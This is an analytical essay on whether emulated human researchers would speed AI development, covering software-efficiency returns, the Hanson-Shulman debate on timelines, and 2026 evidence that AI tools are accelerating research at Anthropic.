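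Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of computers would slow research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimate how easily extra thinking can replace extra computing power in AI research. In their baseline model, thinking replaces computing power easily. In another, which accounts for experiments growing along with the largest AI models, it hardly does so at all, and even a large number of automated researchers would achieve little without more computers. The data are too limited to show which model is right.

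Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a middle case in which computing power accounts for two thirds of research output. Doubling the number of researchers without adding computing power would then increase research output by only 26 per cent. This cuts the effective return about threefold, to below 1. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets to measure how much computing power affects their output.

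### Applying the estimates to emulations

Tadepalli finds that an explosion in AI research requires AI both to become cheaper to run fast enough and to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his simulations. An emulation that can do everything a human researcher does would have an advantage over present AI systems, because it would meet the second condition from the start. The first condition, considered on its own, holds in 56 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that these shares are not probabilities and that his model leaves out computers for experiments.

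Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9 per cent, though it has been increasing. Better AI still speeds up only part of the research. In Shulman's model, by contrast, any doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers who can each do all of the work.

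On the other hand, software that must reproduce a particular person's mind probably has less room for efficiency gains than AI software. The first two of Davidson and Houlden's adjustments, which raise r from 1.4 to 4, count gains from making AI models more capable. A project that aimed only to run the same minds with less computing power would get none of these gains. Leaving out those two adjustments and applying the next two reductions in the same proportions lowers r to about 0.6, even before returns decline. This rough calculation, based on image-recognition data, suggests that estimates near or above 1 may be too high for emulation software.

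Ordinary algorithms may be a closer comparison for brain simulation, since both must keep giving the right answer as they get faster. According to a survey that Eth and Davidson cite, close to half of algorithm families have barely improved over several decades on large problems, while about a quarter have doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. Nobody knows which group brain simulation would belong to.

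Gains could also stop suddenly when one part of the program becomes the main cost. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system whose total cost has two parts, only one of which AI can improve. Progress is rapid until the improvable part costs almost nothing, and then it stalls, a pattern they call a "growth spurt". The 2026 memo's design for an emulation has already reached a similar point. Memory determines how many chips it needs, so faster arithmetic would not allow the same chips to run more emulations. The next large saving would have to come from storing less information about each synapse or storing it more cheaply.

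Experiments might slow the improvement of emulation software less than they slow AI research. An engineer would test a shortcut by running the altered emulation and checking that it still thought normally. If the software became twice as efficient, the same computers could run twice as many researchers and twice as many tests. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic case depends on experiments that keep getting larger, which would not happen if the brain stayed the same size. Engineers would also not have to retrain a mind from scratch after every improvement, which can take months for a large AI model.

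The emulations would still have to wait for the results of their tests. Some errors might show only after weeks or months, as a gradual loss of memory or a change in personality. At five times human speed, a test lasting one subjective month takes six days, and one lasting a subjective year takes 73. More efficient software would make room for more tests at once but would not shorten any of them unless it also raised the speed limit. If every doubling of efficiency had to pass such a test before the next could begin, a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, would take at least two months with the shorter test and two years with the longer one. If the project skipped the tests, its research staff would be running on untested changes to their own brains.

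Even if r is below 1, better software would add to the effect of new hardware. If the supply of computers grows at a steady rate g, software efficiency eventually grows at a rate of r·g/(1 − r), and the number of emulated researchers grows at g/(1 − r). With r at 0.6, the number of researchers would grow 2.5 times as fast as the hardware. If the hardware doubled every year, the number of researchers would double about every five months.

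Faster research could in turn speed up hardware growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for accelerating growth when progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. With emulations, lower costs would leave more income to spend on computers, and emulated engineers could design better chips. Progress could then accelerate even if software research alone had an r of 0.6, but the speed of chip production would limit the pace.

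## What running or mapping brains would teach AI designers

AI designers might gain more from finding out how a brain learns and reasons than from making an emulation run on fewer chips. The more efficient emulation would still think like the person it copies, whereas designers could build a brain's abilities into a different kind of machine once they understood them. Brain research could give them some of this knowledge before anyone makes a human emulation. Once emulations existed, researchers could also alter them, record every neuron and restart from a saved state, which is impossible with a living brain.

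### Partial emulations as a route to AI

Bostrom thinks that progress on brain emulation will tend to advance brain-inspired AI as well. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on his book, quotes his view that AI will probably arrive first even if emulation progresses quickly, "because of the possibility of neuromorphic AIs based on partial emulations".

An emulation needs an accurate model of every part of the brain that matters to thought, while an AI designer may need a model of only one or two of those parts. If neuroscientists worked out how the cortex learns but could not model the rest of the brain, the emulation would fail. Designers could still use the learning rule in an artificial network and engineer everything else.

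*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops this argument. It defines a partial emulation as anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron. Some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others because they are deep, rare or slow to change, so the author expects knowledge of the brain to arrive piecemeal over many years.

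The author also considers three ways a project might avoid helping AI designers, and finds none convincing. It could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but it would still have to develop methods for copying small pieces of cortex, which others could use. It could leave out long-term learning, but the frozen emulation would be about as useful as a current language model. Or it could use machine learning to fill in whatever it had failed to measure, but a component trained to perform well doesn't have to work the way the human part does, so each one would make the result less like a person and more like ordinary AI.

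The coupling argument is weakest at the step from parts to a whole mind. One commenter in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objected that getting from neurons to brain-inspired AI should be about as hard as getting from transistors to AI built from scratch. Another replied that neurons, unlike transistors, are already optimised for producing intelligence, and that the brain provides a working example of how to put them together.

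A working example helps designers only if they can tell which of its features matter, and a wiring map may not be enough for that. The Forum essay suggests that connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring, might be an exception to the case against emulation research because it doesn't try to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm. The essay cites the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argued in 2023 that connectomics "seems great" from the standpoint of AI risk. The worm gives some support to this distinction between mapping a brain and reverse-engineering how it learns, since researchers have had its wiring map for forty years without producing a faithful emulation. But the elephantnose fish study used a wiring map to model how one circuit learns, so maps can also help researchers understand learning.

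### Eth's comparison of technologies

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) examines which technologies each route requires and which route each technology would favour. The table summarises its analysis.

| Technology | AI built from scratch | Brain-inspired AI | Emulation | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Required | Required | Required, probably in larger amounts | Helps all three; abundance may favour emulation over brain-inspired AI |
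| AI research | Required | Helps indirectly | Helps indirectly | Favours AI built from scratch |
| Neuroscience | Not required | Required, especially general principles | Required, especially details | Favours brain-inspired AI if probes lag behind |
| Nanoscale neural probes | Not required | Useful | Probably required | Favours emulation over brain-inspired AI, and both over AI built from scratch |

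Measuring the brain's details is different from understanding its principles, which limits Bostrom's coupling between emulation and brain-inspired AI. A project could collect the measurements an emulation needs and still not know how the brain solves problems. Designers of brain-inspired AI could also do without many of those measurements, because they can invent their own algorithms where they don't know how the brain works.

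Nanoscale neural probes are hypothetical devices, small enough to record activity within synapses and numerous enough to cover large circuits in a living brain. Eth thinks emulation probably needs them because much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells. Neurons compute within their branches as well as at their synapses, and they communicate using about 10 common neurotransmitters and 200 less common signalling chemicals. Brain slices show structure but not activity, and electrodes on single cells record too few neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed combining scans of dead tissue with experiments on neurons in dishes. Eth doubts this would be enough, since cells in a dish can behave quite differently from cells in a brain.

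Eth argues that probes might help emulation arrive first, even though they would also speed up brain-inspired AI, because the two technologies depend on similar research and are likely to arrive close together. Suppose brain-inspired AI would arrive in 50 years, emulation in 52 and AI built from scratch in 65. If probes brought brain-inspired AI forward by three years and emulation by six, emulation would arrive first, in 46 years, and brain-inspired AI would follow in 47.

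The example no longer holds if AI built from scratch is far ahead, as it is now. If such AI arrived in five years, probes would affect only which technology came second. Methods for studying dead tissue have also improved since Eth wrote. Expansion microscopy can identify several kinds of protein at a synapse, and current plans for emulation mostly follow the approach he doubted. If that approach works, emulation will not depend on probes, and there will be less reason to think probes favour emulation over brain-inspired AI.

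### The 2011 workshop

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had tried to judge this effect earlier, at a two-day workshop after its 2011 Singularity Summit. According to the LessWrong discussion, the workshop's report described brain-inspired AI as likely to come before emulation. The participants' "collective best guess" was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, and the most important tiebreaker was that doing so would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how the organisers had collected the estimates.

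The commenters quote an estimate of a roughly 14 per cent chance of a "win" if AI built from scratch came first. This is a judgement about how well that AI would turn out, not about how much brain research would contribute to it. People also associate an estimate of 85 per cent with the workshop, but the discussion does not mention it. Unless we know what question the participants were answering, that figure is not evidence that emulation research would lead to brain-inspired AI.

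### One day sooner for $100 million

The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates that investing $100 million in emulation before human-level AI arrives would make it arrive about a day sooner.

The calculation multiplies two fractions. The memo attributes about 3 per cent of AI progress to neuroscience. It also estimates that the world spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on the kinds of neuroscience relevant to AI, so $100 million is about 7 per cent of a year's spending. On these figures, the investment would add 7 per cent of the progress that neuroscience contributes in a year:

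0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

The memo's low and high cases are 0.2 and 4 days. The answer doesn't depend on how far away human-level AI is. If it is further away, the $100 million is a smaller share of the neuroscience done before then, but neuroscience also has more AI progress to contribute to, and the two effects cancel.

The 3 per cent is a judgement based partly on history. The memo lists 20 major advances in deep learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience on only two: the original idea of a neural network and convolutional networks, a 1989 design for recognising images. It finds a weak influence on five and none on the other 13, which include the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Influence has sometimes gone from AI to neuroscience. Richard Sutton developed a method of learning from reward in 1988, nearly a decade before neuroscientists found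 signals in the brain that resembled it.

An average of one day could come from a small chance of a much larger effect. The memo also considers what it calls a generous scenario, in which neuroscience has a 20 per cent chance per decade of making a discovery that advances AI by five years. A decade of relevant research costs about $14 billion, so $100 million would buy 0.7 per cent of it and about a 1 in 700 chance of producing the discovery. The expected gain would be two or three days, but almost every such investment would achieve nothing.

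The Forum essay accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to how little neuroscience has achieved in absolute terms. This is compatible with the memo's estimate. The next $100 million could easily contribute nothing to AI, while a project that came close to emulating a human brain would have had to learn a great deal about how brains learn. Such a project would also cost far more. If the memo's central estimate is scaled in proportion to spending, $10 billion would make AI arrive about 80 days sooner, but past averages are a poor guide to a project that succeeds where earlier neuroscience failed.

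At least one company is pursuing such a discovery. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, reports that Flourish aims to cut the power AI uses by more than a factor of ten. The startup plans its own neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes, and will study cortical columns, groups of neurons that many researchers think are important for processing information. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years and hopes to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices before then.

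Flourish raised $500 million, more than ten times the memo's estimate of annual world spending on emulation. The funding shows that investors take the idea of borrowing from the brain seriously, and the company's microscopes could produce data useful to emulation researchers. But the funding and plans do not show that the brain has a simple central algorithm, or that Flourish can find it before conventional AI research makes it unnecessary.

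### Altering a running emulation

A working emulation would give neuroscientists a brain they could measure completely. They could record every model neuron, change one, and run the same moment again to see the effect. They could also test alterations to the whole brain, as Shulman proposed. They could mimic a drug by changing how strongly one type of receptor responds throughout the model, or a genetic change by adjusting every neuron that uses the affected protein. Surgery would mean deleting or adding a connection, and they could go back to a saved copy if the result was bad.

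Small biological changes can apparently affect how a person thinks. For example, the memo mentions that changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects cognitive style. But it says that making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger intervention than any drug or minor genetic variation, and that the results would probably be harder to interpret than those of changing an artificial system whose structure the designers chose.

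Costs would also limit trial and error. Suppose one alteration in a thousand made an emulation 1 per cent more productive without side effects, and the gains compounded. Doubling productivity would take 70 successes and about 70,000 trials. At the memo's central hardware cost and five times human speed, a trial lasting one subjective hour costs $8,000, so the search would cost about $560 million. If every trial had to last a subjective month to reveal slow damage, the search would cost about $400 billion.

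Experimenters could save most of that money by testing every alteration briefly and giving longer tests only to the most promising few. They would still need many repeated tests to distinguish a 1 per cent gain from chance. Even a successful search might not teach AI designers much, because they would know that an alteration worked in one brain but not why.

### Cheaper minds and better minds

Yudkowsky argues that nobody could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without understanding them well enough to upgrade them. If he is right, AI designers could also learn from that work. A team that could replace a brain circuit with a much shorter program would have to know what the circuit did, and could then try to write a program that did it better.

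An engineer could make some savings without knowing what any part of the brain is for. Skipping inactive synapses and using less precise arithmetic would together save about 50-fold in the memo's central case. Developers of language models likewise make them cheaper to run without being able to explain most of what happens inside them. A thousandfold saving would require another factor of 20. Yudkowsky's argument is more plausible for that further saving, unless training a smaller network could achieve it automatically.

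Hanson doubts that access to the brain's "code" would help AI designers much. He expects the code to be so tangled that inspecting it would speed up AI research by less than a factor of two. If emulated researchers would otherwise need 20 years to build AI from scratch, they would still need more than ten with access to their own code.

Nobody has measured this factor for a brain, but experience with language models gives Hanson some support. Their developers can read every number in a model and watch every step of its computation, yet most improvements have come from better training methods, data and hardware. Designers might learn more from a brain if it does something AI still does badly, such as learning continuously over many years. Even a twofold speed-up would matter to competing companies, but Hanson expects a much larger effect from running researchers a thousand times faster.

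### Extending a method beyond human level

Designers might understand a brain well enough to reproduce it but not to surpass it. Chalmers's test is whether designers can easily extend a method beyond human level. Copying a brain more accurately fails that test, so the question for modified emulations is whether successive modifications can keep producing gains.

Eth thinks adjustments could make either an emulation or an AI built from scratch more intelligent than any biological human, but that the brain's architecture would limit how far and how fast an emulation could improve. An engineer who added neurons to an emulated cortex would have to connect them to regions that evolved to work with a cortex of normal size, then wait to see whether the mind could learn to use them. Selecting the best-educated copies, as Shulman suggests, would show the most a human brain could achieve but would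 not change its design.

Brain-inspired AI would probably be easier to extend than an emulation. Its designers would have chosen how the parts fit together, and could enlarge or retrain the system without preserving anyone's personality. They could also discard whatever turned out to be inconvenient, which is a major advantage, and they wouldn't need to complete an emulation first.

### Distilling an emulation into a smaller network

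Engineers might be able to combine the two approaches by training a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation, a technique called distillation. They would give the emulation many different inputs, record its responses, and adjust the smaller network until it responded the same way. The result would be an ordinary neural network, which they could enlarge and train further using familiar methods.

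The resources needed to train the smaller network depend on what it can learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could train a replacement for each region on the signals entering and leaving it. Tens of billions of neurons, each firing about once a second, would provide a huge amount of data. If the regions are too entangled, the engineers might have only the emulation's behaviour to train on, which would provide far less data because a person speaks only a few words per second.

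Behaviour over months is harder to imitate because examples of it take long to produce. Running an emulation for one subjective year at five times human speed would take 73 days and cost about $70 million on the memo's central figures. The recording would contain more than 30 million examples of what the person does in the next second, but only one example of how she changes over a year. Recording a thousand such years, from copies given different experiences, would cost about $70 billion.

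Small mistakes in an imitation would also accumulate. If it forms a slightly different memory today, it will approach tomorrow's problem differently and learn something different from it. The Forum essay describes a similar danger for emulations whose gaps engineers fill with machine learning. Such an emulation might behave like a human for 30 seconds, then slowly diverge as it applied learning methods that no human brain uses. This might not matter to an AI designer, since the emulation could still be useful, but a company that wanted a trusted physicist's judgement throughout a long project would no longer be getting it.

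People are already trying to train models on brain data without building an emulation first. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. No instrument can record a living human brain neuron by neuron, so such a model has to learn from much coarser data than an emulation would provide.

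### Why the earlier effect has better support

The case that emulation research will help AI designers before the first emulation is stronger than the case that it will help them a lot afterwards. Early help requires only some parts of the research to succeed, neuroscience has influenced AI at least twice before, and a well-funded company is now looking for more ideas to borrow from it. The evidence on how much this early research would help is much weaker, and the record since 1989 suggests that it will help only a little unless neuroscientists discover something fundamental.

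Nobody can yet do the experiments that would show what emulations could teach AI designers, but much of the most valuable knowledge could probably be gained before any emulation runs. An emulated researcher has to be able to learn, so the team that builds her must first work out the brain's learning rules and test them in animals. AI designers could start using those rules while the team was still preparing to scan a human brain. A running emulation could then help explain how the brain is organised, but its designs would have to compete with AI that already used the earlier discoveries.

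## How soon emulated researchers could build AI from scratch

Emulated researchers could build AI from scratch instead of working on brains. Salamon and Shulman consider a world with emulations unstable because, if human researchers can design such an AI, emulated ones can do it faster. An emulation economy would then end either in AI built from scratch or in what Salamon calls "the stable cessation of research".

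This argument is hard to fault. A faithful copy of an AI researcher would be as good at the job as the original, and her employer could speed her up or make more copies. Only a lasting ban, a catastrophe or a loss of interest would keep such researchers from eventually succeeding. But "faster" could mean a month or a century. Salamon also describes the present world as unstable, even without emulations, and expects it to end in totalitarian rule, an intelligence explosion that people control, one that they don't, or extinction.

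How much emulations matter therefore depends on how long they would take to build AI. If they did it within weeks, the emulation era would be little more than the last stage of AI research, but if it took them many subjective centuries, they would build a civilisation of their own first.

### A million copies for a month

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 exchange in which Shulman argued that emulated researchers could build AI from scratch in a very short time. Hanson had written that he expected the technical problems to be very hard, based on his own experience in AI, though a society as rich as the one he was describing might solve them.

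Shulman asked Hanson to imagine being the emulated researcher himself. Hanson would first spend a hundred years studying relevant work, which would take eight hours of ordinary time, and then split into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a human. Shulman asked whether those copies would really be unable to build a superhuman AI within a month. He then asked the same about a million, a billion and a trillion copies of John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the first computers. He also asked how many people like von Neumann had ever worked on AI.

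At a thousand times human speed, each of the million copies would do 83 years of work in a month, for a total of 83 million years. If about a thousand people had been working on AI at any one time since the field began in the 1950s, they had done roughly 50,000 years of work. Shulman was asking whether 1,600 times that much work, all by people of Hanson's ability or better, could still fail.

### Ten doublings

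Hanson answered this kind of objection in a blog post defending the premise of his book. Some readers had told him that even if emulations came first, ordinary AI would appear a few hours later, so the period between them was not worth studying. He reasoned as follows:

1. At past rates of progress, AI built from scratch would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield, and longer in most. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in 20 years, and they typically put it at 5 to 10 per cent of the way.
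2. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries contain 20 doublings.
3. The economy grows mainly through innovation, so it doubles only when people's abilities have, on average, doubled in every sector. If AI keeps pace with the other sectors, it still needs 20 doublings however quickly they come.
4. If emulations arrive when AI is halfway to human level, ten doublings remain.
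5. An emulation economy that doubled every month would get through them in ten months.

If emulations experienced a century or more during each doubling, they would have at least a thousand years of their own history, which Hanson thought was plenty for a book.

He considered several adjustments. Even if the chance to inspect brain circuits doubled the speed of AI research, which he thought unlikely, five doublings would remain. The era would last longer if computer hardware improved more slowly, or if some growth came from building more emulations instead of from new ideas. If half of growth came from building more emulations, ten steps of innovation would take 20 doublings.

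Hanson's and Shulman's timelines were closer than their tone suggests. One expected human-level AI within about ten months of the emulation economy starting to grow rapidly, and the other within about one month. They disagreed mostly about how much else would happen first.

The third step is the weakest because it assumes that AI research would advance only as fast as the average sector. It could advance faster, since the prize for reaching superintelligence first would give investors a strong reason to prioritize it.

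### Hanson's case against a sudden jump

Hanson set out the opposing view in an extreme form. Suppose a million emulated researchers, each 100 times as productive as an average one, run a million times faster than humans. If the field has had only a thousand average researchers until then, its research input rises by a factor of

(10⁶ × 100 × 10⁶) / 10³ = 10¹¹.

Dividing 300 years by a hundred billion gives about a tenth of a second.

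His simplest reply was that running an emulation a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so a million of these researchers would cost as much as a trillion at human speed. At the 2026 memo's central figure of 20,000 chips per emulation, the researchers would need 200 million times the world's forecast stock of chips. Even if every chip went to AI research, the economy would have to double nearly 28 times to supply that many, and Hanson thought only ten doublings remained. If engineers could fit an emulation onto one chip, it would still take 13 doublings.

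Shulman's version is much cheaper. A million copies at a thousand times human speed cost as much as a billion at normal speed. If each of those billion needed 20,000 chips, the economy would have to double almost 18 times, again more than Hanson's ten. If each needed one chip, the total would be only ten times the forecast stock of chips, which would take a little over three doublings. The cost argument counts against Shulman's scenario while emulations are expensive, but it is much weaker once they are cheap, provided that hardware can run them at a thousand times human speed.

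Hanson also argued that emulations would speed up innovation in any field that does not depend strongly on physical processes, so AI would gain only modestly on the rest of the economy. This reply is about how many times the economy would double before superintelligence arrived. If emulations improved chip design, law and accounting as quickly as AI, more would change in that time, but superintelligence would arrive just as soon.

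He doubted that employers could pick researchers 100 times better than average. Some scientists publish far more than others, but this is partly luck, and copies of a star from early in her career might do no better than anyone else on a different topic. That is a fair point about talent, but an employer could copy the star after her successes, with everything she had learned, and set the copies to work on the same topic.

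He also argued that most innovation comes from outside formal research, and that advances in one area depend on advances elsewhere. The history of AI partly supports him. Today's language models learned from text that people put on the internet for other reasons, and at first ran on graphics chips that companies had developed for video games. A million brilliant AI researchers in 1980 would have had neither the text nor the chips, although some of them might have designed the chips.

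Finally, he argued that extra researchers bring diminishing returns. Doubling the number of people in a field probably doubles the number of papers, but not useful progress. He wrote that where people had measured the relationship, progress looked more like the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many researchers would only double the rate of progress.

In support, he pointed out that if progress rose in proportion to research, countries that spent more on research should grow much faster, and they do not. This evidence is weaker than it looks because countries can use discoveries made abroad. Research could therefore have a high return for the world without making the countries that fund it grow faster than others.

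### What square-root returns would change

If progress follows the square root of research input, a hundred-billion-fold increase in input speeds it up about 316,000 times. Three hundred years of progress would then take a little over eight hours, compared with a tenth of a second if progress were proportional to input. That difference would be enormous to a fast emulation but would hardly matter to a human observer. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't produce Hanson's long era, so his argument depends mostly on cost.

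A more affordable increase would be from a thousand researchers to a million emulations running at human speed. If the rate of progress grew with the square root of the number of researchers, the emulations would take nearly five years to do the 150 years of research that Hanson thought might remain.

His square-root rule describes what extra researchers add at a given moment. A separate problem is that a field's easiest discoveries usually come first. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling regularly takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This doesn't confirm or contradict the square-root rule, because both effects can operate together. But it means "past rates of progress" may have depended on a research workforce that kept growing.

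If AI research had needed 4 per cent more researchers each year to keep up its old pace, the workforce would have grown about 360-fold over 150 years. With square-root returns, the total effort would equal more than 900 years of work by the original workforce, and emulated researchers would have to supply all of it.

The table shows how long 150 years of progress would take under each assumption. In the last two rows, research input starts at its old level when emulations arrive and then grows with the economy.

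| Research input | Progress proportional to input | Square-root returns | Square-root returns, ideas getting harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times larger | 55 days | 5 years | 29 years |
| 1 million times larger, as in Shulman's challenge | 79 minutes | 55 days | 11 months |
| 100 billion times larger | 0.05 seconds | 4 hours | 1 day |
| Doubling every month | 10 months | 19 months | 2 years |
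| Doubling every year | 7 years | 11 years | 17 years |

Shulman's challenge holds up fairly well. He said his million copies would need one month to build AI. Even on Hanson's assumption about returns, they would need about two months, or eleven if ideas also became harder to find. Anyone who could afford that many fast emulations would probably not wait long for AI.

If the emulation economy doubles every month, as in the fourth row, the other assumptions matter much less. Exponential growth soon outweighs diminishing returns, so the time emulated researchers would need stays between ten months and two years. If the economy doubled only once a year, which the supply-chain calculations suggest is nearer the limit for known production methods, they would need between 7 and 17 years.

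Hanson applied diminishing returns to speed as well as numbers, although the evidence he described is about numbers. If progress rose in proportion to speed, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and only the number of researchers had square-root returns, Shulman's copies would need less than two days to do the 150 years of work. Experiments would then limit progress. By Amdahl's law, if even 1 per cent of the work had to wait for experiments, the work would still take at least a year and a half.

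### Centuries that turned out to be decades

Every figure in the table is based on 150 years of remaining work. Hanson thought it plausible that ordinary AI would take centuries. He knew that some people expected it within a decade or two because recent demonstrations had impressed them, but he remembered earlier demonstrations that had seemed just as impressive for their time.

That estimate is now badly out of date, since AI systems already do part of their own developers' work. Hanson asked specialists about progress in their own subfields and assumed that each subfield would keep advancing at its slow past rate. His method could not have predicted that a single approach, training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, would bring rapid progress in language, vision, programming and mathematics together.

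The rest of his calculation still applies if AI is closer than he assumed. The number of doublings left is the years of work remaining at the old pace divided by 15. If 15 years of work remained when the first emulations started, AI would be one doubling away, and an economy doubling monthly would reach it in a month. Emulations would have time for about one career. If no work remained, there would be no emulation era.

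The same events have strengthened the first half of Salamon's argument. People have much less reason now than when she gave her talk to doubt that human researchers will ever design human-level AI. But the closer human researchers come to doing it, the less it matters that emulated researchers could do it faster.

### What AI systems have done for AI research

AI systems also provide the first real test of what copyable researchers can do for AI research, because developers can already copy them and run them quickly. The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about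 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing and staff.

METR concluded that since October 2025, Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks an estimated 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes from an index that combines scores on many tests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

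METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. It guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Simply dividing the increase in that proportion suggests that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders cannot check the central judgement because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. But METR had the right to disclose the removals, took no payment for the work, and shared its highest-level conclusions freely. Its estimate is therefore more credible than a company's account of its own productivity.

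The acceleration surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### A second route to the square root

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce this result. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

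In her account, a model's capability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently the software uses that power. Anthropic calls its efficiency improvements "compute multipliers". If the computing power used for training grows no faster than before, researchers must find these improvements two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, in the simple model

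rate of improvement = √(labour × experimental computing).

If computing for experiments stays on its previous trend, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks the figure today might be about ten. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar increase of about 12 times.

Cotra also arrives at a square root, but her reason is that researchers run short of computers, not that they get in each other's way, as Hanson argues. Both effects could apply at once. Cotra describes a tenfold increase as equivalent to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside, rather than to hiring ten people for each one. If adding people had square-root returns, a company would need a hundred times as many to match that increase, and she doubts that Anthropic could have matched it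 however many people it hired.

Her model allows a rough comparison with emulations. Suppose Anthropic emulated its whole research staff and ran the emulations at five times human speed, the most the 2026 memo considers feasible on current chips. Improvements would arrive about 2.2 (√5) times as fast. If the emulations also worked twice as many hours a week, as Hanson suggests they might, improvements would arrive about 3.2 times as fast. Cotra infers that AI systems have already produced a speedup of two to three times.

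The emulations would cost much more. A staff of 1,000 would need 20 million chips, a fifth of the forecast world stock, at a rent of about $350 billion a year. Those chips would be unavailable for experiments, so the real gain might well be smaller.

Self-reports, including the figure of 12, call for caution. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI tools had made them a median of three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The difference suggests that people use some of the time saved on work they would not otherwise have done. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

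### Tasks that are easy to check

AI has progressed fastest on work where a computer can check the answer. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, counted in the time people need for it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon in METR's original tests doubled every four months. In the update, which adds tasks that would take people far longer, some abilities are still improving exponentially, although models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at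 coding.

The research group Epoch AI likewise finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by automatically rewarding correct answers. The group warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

This pattern bears on Hanson's assumption that AI would keep pace with other sectors. AI research consists largely of programming, so the first artificial researchers have helped their own field much more than most others, and world economic growth has not sped up in the same way. Emulations might fit Hanson's assumption better, because an emulated lawyer would be as good at law as an emulated programmer would be at programming, and each could speed up her own profession.

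But his view of diminishing returns looks reasonable so far. Cotra estimates that a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the pace of progress at a company focused on AI. Nothing like Shulman's month of research has happened, although nobody has yet had as many researchers as Shulman describes with the ability of senior scientists.

### Research judgement

Anthropic says its employees take on more responsibility as they gain experience. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced employees are given a goal and design the approach, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. AI systems have moved up quickly from the lowest of these levels, but it is still unclear how well they perform near the highest.

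Newsroom America describes two METR tests of judgement. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on easier, more checkable tasks from METR's original set.

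The assessment at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

Emulating a senior scientist would copy this judgement, so the emulation would have it from the first day. This is the strongest reason to think that emulations could still add something. If AI made programming and routine experiments take almost no time or effort, the pace of research would depend on how quickly researchers could choose good experiments and interpret the results. Running the researchers who do this best five times faster could speed up the whole field, as long as there were enough computers.

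But models are also improving at judgement. A year ago, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations. It now rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because people have to score the results and may disagree.

### Whether the acceleration will compound

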